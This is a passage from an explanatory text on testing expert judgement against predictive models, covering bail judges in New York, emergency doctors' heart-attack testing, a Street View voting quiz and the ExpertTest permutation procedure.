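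That still doesn't prove a mistake. A judge might know that a defendant will probably miss court and still consider jail too harsh, especially since a stay in a New York City jail lasts about two months on average. But a judge who thinks this way should jail only people who are even riskier than that defendant. Nobody can check this directly for a single judge, because judges don't record their risk estimates, but it can be checked indirectly by comparing judges.

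Like the test of the predicted judge, this comparison relies on cases reaching judges almost at random, which they do because New York's bail judges work in shifts on a rotating calendar. It has five steps:

1. Group the cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and keep the groups with at least five judges. The average group has 909 cases and about 13 judges.
2. Within each group, rank the judges by the share of defendants they release, and divide them into five classes from most to least lenient.
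3. Take the defendants whom the most lenient class released. Outcomes exist for all of them.
4. On paper, jail more of these defendants, starting with the highest predicted risk, until the detention rate matches that of a stricter class.
5. Compare the missed court dates that remain with those in the stricter class's real caseload.

Because the judges see similar defendants, a stricter judge in effect gets the lenient judge's caseload and jails some extra people from it. Comparing the two judges shows whether those extra people were the right ones to jail.

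The most lenient group of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next group jailed 66 more out of every 1,000. If it had chosen these additional defendants in order of predicted risk, all 66 would have come from the riskiest 12%. Only about 22 did, and the other 44 were spread across the rest of the risk range.

Perhaps those 44 had something wrong with them that only a person in the courtroom could see. If so, the stricter judges should have prevented at least as many missed court dates as the simulation did. They prevented far fewer:

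| Compared with the most lenient judges | Second most lenient class | Average of the four stricter classes |
|---|---|---|
| Extra detention by the judges, in percentage points | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| Fall in missed court dates that the judges achieved | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Extra detention needed for the same fall, in order of predicted risk | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| Fall from the judges' amount of extra detention, in order of predicted risk | 20.1% | 32.9% |

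Even the strictest group of judges, which jailed 22.3 percentage points more of its defendants than the most lenient group, could have achieved the same results with about half of that extra detention.

This comparison assumes that the most lenient judges are no better than stricter ones at using information missing from the records. The simulation starts from the people the most lenient judges released, so the model would get credit for any such skill. If those judges were unusually good at spotting gang tattoos, for example, the people they released would be safer than their records suggested. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this assumption by training a new model only on defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, and using it to predict the behaviour of those whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had special skill, the predicted risks would have been too low,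 but they were about right at every level.

The method reveals little about the 17.1% of defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. Their outcomes are missing, and the simulation doesn't use them because it only adds detentions. It can show that stricter judges chose the wrong additional people to jail, but it can't show whether the most lenient judges jailed the right people.

### How much of the simulated gain survives the worst case

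Court officials would probably also like to know what would happen if a model ranked every defendant, which would mean releasing some people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues did have to impute outcomes for those people. They ranked all defendants by predicted risk, simulated releasing the safest, and gave each newly released defendant the outcome of similar people whom judges had released.

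In the final figures, which Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018, crime falls by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or the jailing rate falls by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. (The working paper's abstract has 24.8% and 42.0%.) The second option would cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to about 15%. In a similar simulation on the felony cases from 40 large counties, where "crime" also includes being arrested again, the reductions were smaller, at 18.8% for crime and 24.5% for the jailing rate.

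The gang-tattoo problem casts doubt on these figures, but Kleinberg and colleagues give two reasons to think it doesn't invalidate them. The first is that most of the gain comes from jailing people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are in the data. If the release rate stays constant, re-ranking amounts to a series of swaps in which the riskiest released defendant goes to jail and the safest jailed one goes home. Towards the end of the series, the simulation releases even people of above-average risk, because the people it jails in exchange are still so dangerous.

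The other reason is a deliberately pessimistic calculation. At any level of predicted risk, the most lenient judges release some share of defendants, and the records show that these people behave as predicted. The uncertainty is about the rest, whom even those judges would jail. Kleinberg and colleagues multiplied this group's predicted risk by larger and larger factors. At the extreme, they assumed that everyone in the group would have missed court, which would mean the most lenient judges never jailed anyone needlessly. Even then, using the model would reduce crime by about 14% (58.3% of the original estimate) or the number of people in jail by about 19% (44.2% of the original estimate).

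The extreme case strongly favors the judges, since even careful judges are unlikely to be right about everyone they jail. The true value is probably between this case and the main estimate, but the data aren't enough to determine where.

These are estimates of what is possible, not forecasts, because they assume that judges would follow every one of the model's recommendations. Judges in New York also already received a recommendation from a six-item checklist, with questions such as whether the defendant had a phone and a local address, so the model was being compared with judges who had the checklist's help.

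### Why pooling experts can mislead

Most of these results combine the decisions of many judges, which can make good experts look bad. Suppose two judges each hear 200 cases, and we know which defendants would miss court if released. In each caseload, 100 would miss court and 100 would appear. The lenient judge jails 54 of those who would miss court and needlessly jails 10 of those who would appear. The strict judge jails 90 of those who would miss court and 50 of those who would appear. An analyst can adjust the model's threshold to match each judge's number of needless detentions, then count how many missed court dates the model prevents.

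| | Needless detentions per 100 | Missed court dates prevented per 100, judges | Missed court dates prevented per 100, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 10 | 54 | 50 |
| Strict judge | 50 | 90 | 88 |
| Both judges pooled | 30 | 72 | 75 |

Each judge beats the model, but together they lose to it.

The shape of the model's accuracy curve explains this. The curve, which statisticians call a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, plots missed court dates prevented against needless detentions. It rises steeply at first, because the people the model rates riskiest are detained first, and then flattens out. Averaging the two judges gives the midpoint of the straight line between them. A straight line between two points on a curve of this shape runs below the curve. Both judges are slightly above the curve, but not by enough to keep their average above it.

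The model does better than the judges in the pooled comparison because it applies a single threshold to all 400 defendants. The two judges together prevent 144 missed court dates. The model would prevent 138 if it used each judge's own threshold and 150 if it used one threshold for everyone. There are 60 needless detentions in all three scenarios. A court might well want to prevent the extra six missed dates, and it might also dislike having a defendant's freedom depend on which judge is on duty. But the judges are better than the model at telling risky defendants from safe ones, although the pooled figures could suggest the opposite.

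Kleinberg and colleagues partly answer this. They repeated the re-ranking separately for each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads, and the model did better than every one of them. Differences between judges can't explain that result, though it again depends on imputed outcomes. Some of it might come from variation in each judge's own release rate, which often differed between courthouses and months. Averaging over those rates would pull the judge's point below the curve in the same way.

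### Decisions that no preferences could explain

The economist Rambachan (2022) makes a broader objection to pooling in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. A pooled comparison reveals prediction errors only if all the judges have the same preferences, those preferences are the same for every kind of defendant, and the judges all have equally good private information. None of these assumptions is very plausible. Rambachan therefore worked out what an analyst can prove about one judge at a time while assuming as little as possible about what the judge wants or knows.

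With no assumptions at all, the answer is nothing. Suppose a judge releases a 40-year-old who has missed court seven times and jails a 19-year-old with a clean record. Two defences are always available:

- **Preferences.** The judge may think that jail does more harm to a 40-year-old, and so may accept a much higher risk before jailing one. If every recorded feature is allowed to affect the judge's preferences, there can be a different standard for each kind of defendant, and some set of standards will fit almost any decisions. The only requirement is that the jailed defendants of each kind could have been at least as risky as the released ones of the same kind.
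- **Private information.** The judge may have known that this particular 19-year-old was about to flee. If the missing outcomes can take any value, then perhaps everyone in jail would have missed court and the judge foresaw it every time.

Rambachan proves that an analyst must rule out both defences before any pattern of decisions can count as evidence of a prediction error, because either defence is enough on its own.

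The analyst limits the first defence by listing the features that may affect the judge's preferences, such as race and age, and assuming that all other features affect only the judge's estimate of risk. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction. The analyst limits the second defence by using the near-random assignment of judges to put an upper bound on how risky the jailed defendants could have been.

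The test also needs a simple account of how a judge decides. Let p be the chance that a defendant would miss court, a the harm the judge sees in releasing someone who then misses court, and b the harm the judge sees in jailing someone who would have appeared. Releasing the defendant is the better choice when p·a is less than (1 − p)·b, which is the same as

p < b/(a + b)

The right-hand side is the judge's threshold. A judge who considers the two mistakes equally bad has a threshold of 50%, and one who considers a missed court date three times as bad has a threshold of 25%. Under the exclusion restriction, a judge may have one threshold for young white defendants and another for older black defendants, but must apply the same threshold to everyone within each group.

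If the judge's estimates of risk are accurate, everyone released from a group has a risk no higher than the threshold, and everyone jailed has a risk at least as high. The same must be true of averages. So for any two kinds of defendant within a group, x and x′:

failure rate of released defendants of kind x ≤ highest possible failure rate of jailed defendants of kind x′

If the inequality fails for any pair, Rambachan calls the failure a misranking. No threshold could have produced those decisions from accurate estimates. Private information can't explain them either, because p already includes whatever the judge knows.

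The right-hand side of the inequality comes from the other judges. Suppose lenient judges see 100 young white defendants with short criminal records. They release 90, of whom 9 miss court, and jail the other 10. Even if all 10 would have missed court, at most 19 of the 100 would do so if released. A strict judge sees 100 similar defendants, releases 60, of whom 5 miss court, and jails 40. At most 14 of those 40 (19 minus 5) would have missed court, so their average risk is at most 35%, a much more informative limit than 100%.

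Suppose the same judge also releases some young white defendants with long criminal records, and 45% of them miss court. The judge's threshold must be at least 45% to release them but at most 35% to jail the 40 with short records, so no single threshold fits both decisions. The judge could prevent more missed court dates without jailing more people by releasing some of the defendants with short records and jailing some of those with long ones.

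The test is easier to pass because it allows for the possibility that lenient judges were right about everyone they jailed. A prejudiced judge can also pass, so passing doesn't show that a judge is fair. If race is on the list of features that may affect preferences, a judge who sets a harsher standard for black defendants out of hostility will pass, as long as the judge ranks risk correctly among black defendants and among white defendants.

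### Testing 25 New York judges

Rambachan applied the test to the same five years of New York arrests that Kleinberg and colleagues had studied. After exclusions, including all defendants recorded as neither black nor white, the sample had 569,256 cases and 265 judges. Only the 25 busiest judges, who had each heard at least 5,000 cases, had enough for individual tests.

Even those numbers are small once an analyst divides the defendants by their recorded features. Reducing every feature to a yes or no still produced 134,062 combinations, with about four cases each on average. Rambachan therefore trained a model on defendants whom other judges had released, and used it to sort each judge's defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. The test compared the people a judge had released from the five riskiest bands with the people the same judge had jailed from the five safest.

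| Features that may affect the judge's preferences | Judges who fail the test | Judges who fail after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

Without the correction, a few of 25 judges who make no systematic mistakes could fail the test by chance. The correction keeps the chance of even one false accusation at 5%. Rambachan's main result, that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, comes from the lowest corrected figure. The last row looks odd because allowing more possible justifications for judges' decisions should make mistakes harder to detect. This is probably because Rambachan recalculated the bands of predicted risk within each group, so the rows don't compare exactly the same sets of defendants.

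The 20% is five of the 25 busy judges Rambachan tested. It is a minimum for that group, because the test only catches decisions that contradict each other even under the most favorable assumptions about the missing outcomes, and the 20 judges who passed may still make mistakes. We can infer little from it about the other 240 judges in the sample, who heard fewer cases and may be better or worse. The finding is therefore narrower than the abstract's wording suggests.

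The results were similar when Rambachan counted a new arrest, as well as a missed court date, as a bad outcome. Judges usually set an amount of bail, so they also have to guess whether the defendant can pay it. At least 32% of the judges failed a version of the test that took this into account. The paper has since appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Its abstract (Rambachan, 2024) still gives the figure of at least 20%, but describes the mistakes as being about "misconduct risk" instead of failure to appear.

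However, a judge can fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk. The judge might be lenient towards defendants with small children at home, or with some other feature the analyst left off the list. The test would then count a difference in values as a prediction error. Rambachan acknowledges this and recommends trying several lists to see whether the result changes, which is why the table has four rows. A shifting threshold would have a similar effect. If a judge is strict one month and lenient the next, jailing low-risk people in the first month and releasing high-risk people in the second will look like misranking, even if the judge estimated every risk correctly. This inconsistency would still be a fault, but it would be noise rather than a systematic error about defendants.

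For the judges who failed, Rambachan also examined the direction of the mistake. The method uses odds, the chance of an event divided by the chance of its not happening, to compare how much a judge's implied estimates differ between two kinds of defendant with how much the real risks differ. Suppose one kind of defendant really has an 80% chance of missing court and another has a 20% chance. Their odds are 4 and 1/4, a 16-fold difference. If the judge believes the chances are 67% and 33%, the odds are 2 and 1/2, only a fourfold difference, so the judge has reacted too little to the difference in risk. A judge who believed 75% and 43% would also see a fourfold difference, so the measure shows how strongly beliefs respond to the facts but not whether the judge is too optimistic or pessimistic overall.

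The New York judges who failed the test reacted too little to differences in risk. Their decisions implied a smaller gap between predictably safe and predictably risky defendants than the data showed, and most of the contradictions involved defendants at the two ends of the risk scale. In Rambachan's simulations, replacing these judges with an algorithm only at the two ends did at least as well as leaving every decision to them, while replacing them everywhere could do better or worse, depending on the weight given to missed court dates and to detention. The underreaction also fits Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants. It isn't clear from this result why the judges reacted too little. They may have skimmed the criminal record, or read it carefully but given more weight to their impression of the defendant in person.

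## Locating systematic errors: who is tested for a heart attack

Hospitals can check cases with missing outcomes more easily than bail courts can. A patient who isn't tested for a heart attack has no test result, but a missed heart attack often has consequences after the patient goes home. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used those consequences to identify which patients emergency doctors misjudge.

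In this study, a heart attack means a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. A doctor who suspects one starts with an electrocardiogram (ECG), which traces the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Both are cheap, but neither can confirm a blockage. Confirming one requires catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries and injects dye that makes any blockage visible on an X-ray. The cardiologist can open a blocked artery during the same procedure with a small metal tube called a stent. Some patients first have a stress test, which monitors the heart during exercise. The study counts only stress tests and catheterization as "testing". It puts the cost at about $4,000 for a stress test and $28,000 for catheterization, which also carries a small risk of stroke.

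The data cover 246,265 emergency visits to a highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out patients aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as dementia or advanced cancer, because invasive treatment might not help them. Doctors ordered tests after 2.9% of visits, and the yield of testing, meaning the share of tested patients who went on to have a stent or open-heart surgery, was 14.6%.

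### Why a weak model is enough

Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on the tested patients to predict whether a test would lead to treatment. The model used 16,405 features available when the patient arrived, including the main symptom and two years of diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. They then applied it to the quarter of patients they had kept out of the training data.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer use the model only to sort patients into groups, and judge the doctors by what happened to the patients in each group. A departure from the model's predictions is therefore not in itself a mistake. Obermeyer summarizes this rule in a later lecture, *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*, as "algorithm ≠ arbiter of truth". A group is over-tested if the tests that doctors ordered for it found too few blockages to justify their cost. A group is under-tested if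 too many of its untested patients soon died or had a heart attack or a dangerous heart rhythm.

For over-testing, "too few" comes from simple accounting. Let c be the cost of a test, s the cost of treatment, and b the average value of treatment to a patient who tests positive. Testing a group does more harm than good when yield × (b − s) is less than c, or in other words when

yield < c/(b − s)

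If a year of life is worth $150,000, the break-even yield at this hospital is about 12%, according to Mullainathan and Obermeyer's 2021 appendix to the study.

The model's predictions don't appear in this inequality, so a poor model could hide the doctors' mistakes by mixing high-risk and low-risk patients together, but it wouldn't create new ones. For example, if an analyst grouped patients by the last digit of their phone number, every group would have a yield of about 14.6%, and the analyst would find no over-testing. The analyst must fix the groups before looking at the outcomes, because anyone who searches through thousands of groups will find a few with low yields by luck. Testing the groups on patients who were not in the training data guards against that.

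Private information doesn't weaken the conclusion about over-testing either. Doctors who test a few people in a low-risk group presumably choose the ones who worry them most. If even those tests rarely come back positive, whatever the doctors noticed was a poor reason to test.

A model can fail badly on patients unlike those it was trained on. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from an ECG who would need an artery opened, using data from patients who had undergone catheterization. Among such patients, the models ranked someone who needed treatment above someone who didn't 74% to 77% of the time. Among untested patients, they ranked someone who had a major cardiac event within 30 days above someone who didn't only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than chance.

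This can happen because some heart attacks don't show on an ECG. Doctors usually send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for catheterization only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood test. A normal ECG can therefore go with high risk among tested patients, and a model trained on them will learn that association, even though a normal ECG is a good sign in untested patients. An analyst who trusted the model would wrongly conclude that doctors were failing to test high-risk patients. The analyst could discover the error by checking outcomes, because most of the untested patients the model rated as high-risk would stay well.

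### Low-risk patients who had tests

Mullainathan and Obermeyer divided the tested patients into five equal groups by predicted risk. The last column of the table includes untested patients whose predicted risk falls in the same range.

| Predicted risk | Yield of testing | Cost per life-year gained | Patients whom doctors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
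| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

Testing costs $89,714 per life-year on average, below a common limit of $150,000. But that average combines excellent tests with nearly useless ones. A hospital that dropped every test whose cost per life-year was predictably above the limit would drop 62% of all tests.

These costs depend on the assumption that prompt treatment reduces the harm of a blockage by 25%. If the reduction is 20% or 30% instead, testing the three lowest-risk groups still costs more than $150,000 per life-year. Stress tests were poor value at every level of risk, costing about $465,000 per life-year even in the highest-risk fifth.

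### High-risk patients who had none

Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the model's highest-risk group, but not all of this disagreement with the model should be counted as the doctors' error. If the model's predictions were right, testing the untested high-risk patients would uncover 2,738 blockages, ten times the 266 that doctors found in this part of the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this implausible. The doctors had information that the model lacked, such as the ECG, and evidently used some of it to identify the safer patients.

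Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and heart attacks that a later troponin test confirmed. Standard guidelines recommend considering a test for any group in which more than 2% of patients have such an event. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1%, which doesn't justify testing everyone. But when they divided patients into ten risk groups instead of five, 15.6% of untested patients in the top group had an adverse event, as did 6.8% in the next group.

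The top group contains only 0.15% of the untested, about 90 visits, because Mullainathan and Obermeyer set its boundary using tested patients, and few untested patients have such a high predicted risk. Its 15.6% rate therefore represents only around 14 adverse events. The top two groups together had a rate of 8.3% over roughly 540 visits, which is firmer evidence.

Some of these patients may have died of something unrelated to the heart. But in the top quarter of predicted risk, 4.9% of the untested had a confirmed heart attack or a dangerous rhythm, which is well above 2% even without counting other deaths. The records also undercount cardiac events, because they miss non-fatal ones treated at other hospitals, and a large unaffiliated hospital is two blocks away.

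### Were the untested patients too frail to treat?

The doctors might have recognised the danger and still had a good reason not to test. Catheterization is pointless if the patient is too frail for treatment, and a frail patient with a real blockage will show up in the data as having had an adverse event. Outcomes alone don't show whether the doctor overlooked the risk or had a good reason not to test.

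The high-risk untested patients were close in age to the tested patients, averaging 58.5 and 57.8 years respectively, while patients with a recorded reason to avoid treatment were older, averaging 68.5.

A better check uses the two cheap tests, the ECG and troponin. A doctor who suspects a heart attack will order an ECG even for someone too frail for a stent, because the result affects which drugs to give and how closely to monitor the patient. If a patient had no ECG, the doctor probably wasn't worried about their heart. In the top quarter of predicted risk, 19.1% of patients had neither testing nor an ECG, and 4.3% of them had an adverse event. Untested patients without a troponin test made up 41.2% of the same quarter, and 6.6% of them had an adverse event. Both rates are below the 7.5% for all untested patients in that quarter, so the doctors had recognised some of the danger, but they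 seem to have missed most of it.

The ECG result is less certain than the troponin result. In the appendix, which repeats the analysis for the top fifth, the ECG rate is 4.2% with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true rate could be as low as the 2% guideline. The corresponding troponin rate is 6.3% with a standard error of 1.7 points, which is clearly above the guideline.

The strongest evidence comes from comparing the hospital's shifts. The staff who first see a patient, mostly nurses, influence whether the doctor orders a test, and some shifts test more than others. Patients see whichever staff are working when they arrive. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared 3,951 shifts, adjusting for the hour, the day and the time of year. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease.

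For the average patient, arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to survival. For patients in the highest-risk fifth, it lowered the death rate over the following year by 2.5 percentage points, or about a third. If these patients had been too frail to benefit from treatment, more testing would not have helped them.

The size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction. Doctors tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients on the highest-testing quarter of shifts and 5.8% on the lowest. If those 26.5 extra tests per 100 patients prevent 2.5 deaths, about 11 extra tests prevent one death. That is a surprisingly large benefit from tests that find a blockage less than half the time, and the margin of error allows for a far smaller one. The comparison also provides no information about patients who would go untested even on the highest-testing shifts.

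Two equally good models will disagree to some extent by chance, but that can't explain the gap between the doctors' choices and the model's. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained two models on separate halves of the training data. They used one as a stand-in for the doctors, assigning tests to the 1,834 patients with the highest predicted risk, and used the other to judge the choices. The stand-in concentrated its tests on high-risk patients far more than the real doctors did. Private information could still explain the gap, since both models used the same recorded features and the doctors had more to go on, and ruling that out requires looking at patients' outcomes.

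On a cautious estimate, the hospital should test more high-risk patients, adding about 16% to its current number of tests. If it also dropped the 62% of current tests that were poor value, it would do 47% fewer tests overall, and the cost per life-year would fall from $89,714 to $59,390. On a less cautious estimate, it should add nearly as many tests as it now performs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found a similar pattern in 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. In those visits, 52.6% of tests were poor value, and the tests that high-risk patients should have had but didn't came to at least 17.9% of the current number. But Medicare's records are much less detailed than the hospital's and don't show who had an ECG.

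### Why payment can't explain both errors

American hospitals and doctors often earn more when they test more, and health economists have long blamed this for over-testing. Obermeyer's *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* contrasts this explanation with another, that doctors misjudge risk. Both would produce a low average yield from testing, so we can't use the average to tell which is right, but we can use the high-risk patients who weren't tested.

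Suppose a doctor estimates risk correctly and tests everyone above some threshold. Being paid for each test lowers the threshold, so some low-risk patients get unnecessary tests, but everyone above the old threshold is still tested. Payment can therefore cause over-testing but not under-testing. A pressure to test less, such as a shortage of testing rooms, would raise the threshold and cause only under-testing. As with the judges who failed Rambachan's test, no single threshold can explain both errors, so the doctors must be ranking patients' risk incorrectly.

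Pooling decisions from doctors with very low and very high testing thresholds would produce both errors even if every doctor ranked patients perfectly, a problem that also arises with lenient and strict judges. But both errors also appear within groups of shifts with similar testing rates. The lowest-testing shifts tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients and left 94% of the highest-risk patients untested. Differences between high-testing and low-testing teams therefore don't fully explain the errors, though individual doctors may not make both, since each shift includes several doctors.

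Paying doctors to test less can be dangerous if they misjudge risk, because they may not give up their least useful tests first. Doctors on the lowest-testing shifts tested 87% fewer of the lowest-risk patients than doctors on the highest-testing shifts, but also 82% fewer of the highest-risk patients. The Medicare data show the same pattern around weekends, when many hospitals don't staff their testing facilities. Patients who arrived on a Friday or Saturday, and would normally have been tested the next day, were 18% less likely to be tested. The reduction was about as large for high-risk patients as for low-risk ones.

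A hospital that pushed its high-testing teams to test as little as its low-testing teams would save money on useless tests, but some patients with blocked arteries would probably die. Testing less isn't always harmful, however. More experienced doctors ordered fewer tests and matched them better to patients' risk, although this is only a correlation.

### Reading causes from the pattern of errors

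Mullainathan and Obermeyer also tried to work out why the doctors misjudged risk. This part of the study compares the doctors' decisions directly with the model's predictions, so it depends on the model being reasonably good. They describe the results as suggestive.

They first asked how complicated the doctors' reasoning seemed. They built a series of models of heart-attack risk, each limited to a different number of recorded features, and checked how well each one predicted test results and the doctors' decisions to test. The model that best predicted test results used 224 features, while the one that best predicted the doctors' decisions used only 49. The additional risk information in the larger model helped predict who had a blockage but was unrelated to whom the doctors tested.

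The doctors' reactions to the 49 features mostly matched the features' real importance. The doctors seem to have used a limited set of facts fairly sensibly while overlooking many others that mean little individually but add up. Dawes, Meehl and David Faust had suggested the opposite in 1989, that people lose to simpler formulas because they reason in too complicated a way. Mullainathan and Obermeyer think the difference may arise because modern models can learn complex patterns that older formulas couldn't.

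They then looked for facts to which doctors gave too much weight. The model's predicted risk already accounts for symptoms, to the extent that they predict test results, so symptoms should make no further difference to who is tested among patients with the same predicted risk. But patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients at the same predicted risk. Doctors gave too little weight to past laboratory results and vital signs. A possible reason is salience: people give more weight to whatever stands out, and doctors hear about symptoms first but can easily skim two years of blood results.

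Chest pain is also the stereotypical symptom of a heart attack. Psychologists call judging by resemblance to a stereotype representativeness. To measure how representative each symptom was, Mullainathan and Obermeyer calculated how much more common it was in patients with a blockage. Chest pain was about nine times as common in these patients and shortness of breath about twice as common, while nausea and dizziness were a third as common. When they accounted separately for the nine symptoms most typical of a blockage, the excess influence of symptoms in general fell by more than two thirds, so the doctors overreacted mainly to the typical symptoms. Yet more than a third of the 1,069 patients treated for a blockage had come in with a main complaint other than chest pain.

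The doctors may have had a better reason for testing people with chest pain. They could ask what the pain felt like, and the model didn't have that information. If the answers were useful, tests of these patients should have found more blockages than the model predicted. The rate was 2.8 percentage points higher than predicted, but that could easily be chance. Some of the extra testing may therefore be justified, though probably not most of it.

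### When the evidence would mislead anyone

A doctor who sensibly sends home patients with a 0.1% risk of a heart attack will occasionally be wrong, and no amount of skill would prevent it. *Trucks Don't Mean Trump* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Chen and colleagues, 2022) separated this kind of error from avoidable mistakes in a case where everyone's outcome is known.

They used a *New York Times* quiz that showed readers Google Street View images of American neighbourhoods and asked whether most voters there had chosen Donald Trump or Joe Biden in 2020. Readers made more than 16 million guesses about 10,000 images. Some images would mislead anyone. If an image showed the only house with a Trump flag in a strongly Biden neighbourhood, the best guess from the image would be Trump, even though it was wrong.

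The researchers therefore needed to estimate the best possible guess for each image. They trained a model on about 52,000 other Street View images with known election results, then combined its predictions with the share of readers who guessed Trump. The combined model was right about 75.2% of the images. The majority of readers were right about 70.7%, and the average individual guess was right 62.7% of the time. The gaps between these figures divide the individual's errors into three parts:

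- **Unavoidable error, 24.8 points.** Even the best available guess was wrong. (Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this "noise", which elsewhere means inconsistent judgement.)
- **Systematic error, 4.5 points.** The majority did worse than the best available guess.
- **Disagreement between people, 8.0 points.** Individuals did worse than the majority.

If the model misses something useful in the images, some of the readers' avoidable mistakes will count as unavoidable. This makes the readers look better than they were, so the 4.5 points are a minimum.

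To see what misled people, the researchers picked out 21 images for which the model gave Trump less than a 20% chance but over 60% of readers chose Trump. Only 19% of those neighbourhoods had voted for Trump. Pickup trucks appeared in 71% of the images, compared with about 41% of images overall, and all 21 showed wide stretches of open sky. Across the whole set, readers generally overestimated how much a sparsely populated area favours Trump. Trucks and open sky may well be real evidence, as chest pain is, but readers gave them too much weight.

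Training a model to predict people's errors directly, to see which features it uses, can make a sound strategy look like a mistake, as Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues explain. Suppose someone has to guess from a picture whether a neighbourhood voted for Trump or Biden. Trump won 70% of neighbourhoods with a car in the picture and 20% of those without one, and nothing else in the picture matters. The best strategy is to guess Trump whenever there is a car and Biden otherwise, which gives the wrong answer for 30% of the pictures with cars and 20% of the others. In a model of these errors, cars would predict mistaken guesses of Trump. An analyst might then conclude that the person relies too much on cars, even though no other strategy would do better.

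The readers chose to take the quiz, so their mistakes may not be typical of other people. Dividing errors this way is useful more widely because each kind of error has a different remedy. A hospital could retrain its radiologists if they mostly made systematic errors, or ask for second opinions if they mostly disagreed with each other. If even the best possible reading of the scans was often wrong, the hospital would need a different kind of scan.

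## Testing whether experts know something the model does not

Researchers can also use expert decisions to check the model. If doctors can tell apart patients for whom the model gives the same prediction, then either the hospital's data lack something useful or the model has failed to use something in them.

In their study of patients with stomach or bowel bleeding, Alur and colleagues put this as a precise question. Among cases with the same recorded features X, does the expert's judgement still help to predict the outcome Y? Statisticians write the answer "no" as

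Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

where Ŷ is the expert's judgement. The line reads "Y is independent of Ŷ, given X".

Any formula that uses only X must give two patients with the same X the same prediction. Suppose a doctor admits one of them and discharges the other, and over many such pairs the admitted patient is usually the one who has a serious bleed. The doctor must then be responding to something outside X. Noise in the doctor's decisions can't produce this result, because it is unrelated to which patient will bleed. Skill at combining the recorded features can't either, since both patients have the same features.

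What a "yes" means depends on what the analyst holds constant. If the paired patients match on every recorded feature, a yes points to private information, Z. If they match only on the model's score, the doctor may instead have noticed a pattern in the recorded features that the model failed to use, such as two mild symptoms that are dangerous together. (The C term of the lens model equation mixes these two in the same way.)

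### Swapping the expert's decisions

Alur and colleagues' procedure, which they call ExpertTest, has six steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible, beginning with the closest pair.
2. Count the expert's errors in these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two judgements, so that each case gets the one the expert made about the other. Leave the outcomes where they are.
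4. Count the errors again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 1,000, starting from the real data each time.
6. Work out how often the shuffled judgements had fewer errors than the real ones, settling ties by another coin toss.

If the expert can't tell the two cases in a pair apart, which case got which judgement is a matter of luck. The real data are then one more shuffle, equally likely to rank anywhere among the others. The share from step 6 is therefore roughly the p-value, the chance that an expert with no extra knowledge would do at least this well. A share below 5% is usually taken as evidence that the expert knows something the model does not.

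Here are six invented pairs. The two patients in each pair have identical recorded features.

| Pair | One patient | The other patient | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Admitted, bled badly | Discharged, was fine | Two more errors |
| B | Admitted, bled badly | Admitted, was fine | None |
| C | Admitted, bled badly | Discharged, was fine | Two more errors |
| D | Admitted, bled badly | Discharged, was fine | Two more errors |
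| E | Admitted, was fine | Discharged, was fine | None |
| F | Admitted, was fine | Discharged, bled badly | Two fewer errors |

Pairs B and E don't count, because a swap changes the number of errors only if both the decisions and the outcomes differ. Of the other four pairs, the doctor had three the right way round and one the wrong way round. If the doctor were guessing, each pair would be a coin toss, and four tosses have 16 equally likely results. One result gets all four pairs right, which is better than the doctor did, and four get exactly three right, which is a tie. Counting half of the ties, a doctor who was guessing would do this well 3 times in 16, or 19% of the time, so these pairs are poor evidence that the doctor knows something the model does not. With ten times as many pairs in the same proportions, the figure would be below 1 in 1,000.

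A swap never changes how many patients the doctor admits. It either creates one missed bleed and one needless admission, or removes one of each. The result therefore doesn't depend on how much worse the hospital considers a missed bleed than a needless admission, and a doctor's caution neither helps nor hurts the result. This avoids the difference in aims that makes a plain comparison of accuracy so hard to interpret.

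### A less accurate expert who passes

Alur and colleagues built an artificial example to show that an expert can do much worse than a model and still pass. The outcome is the sum of a recorded number X (between −2 and 2), a private number Z (between −1 and 1) and some random noise. The model sees only X and uses it perfectly. The expert sees both numbers but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and adds noise of their own:

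Y = X + Z + noise

Ŷ = sign(X) + sign(Z) + noise

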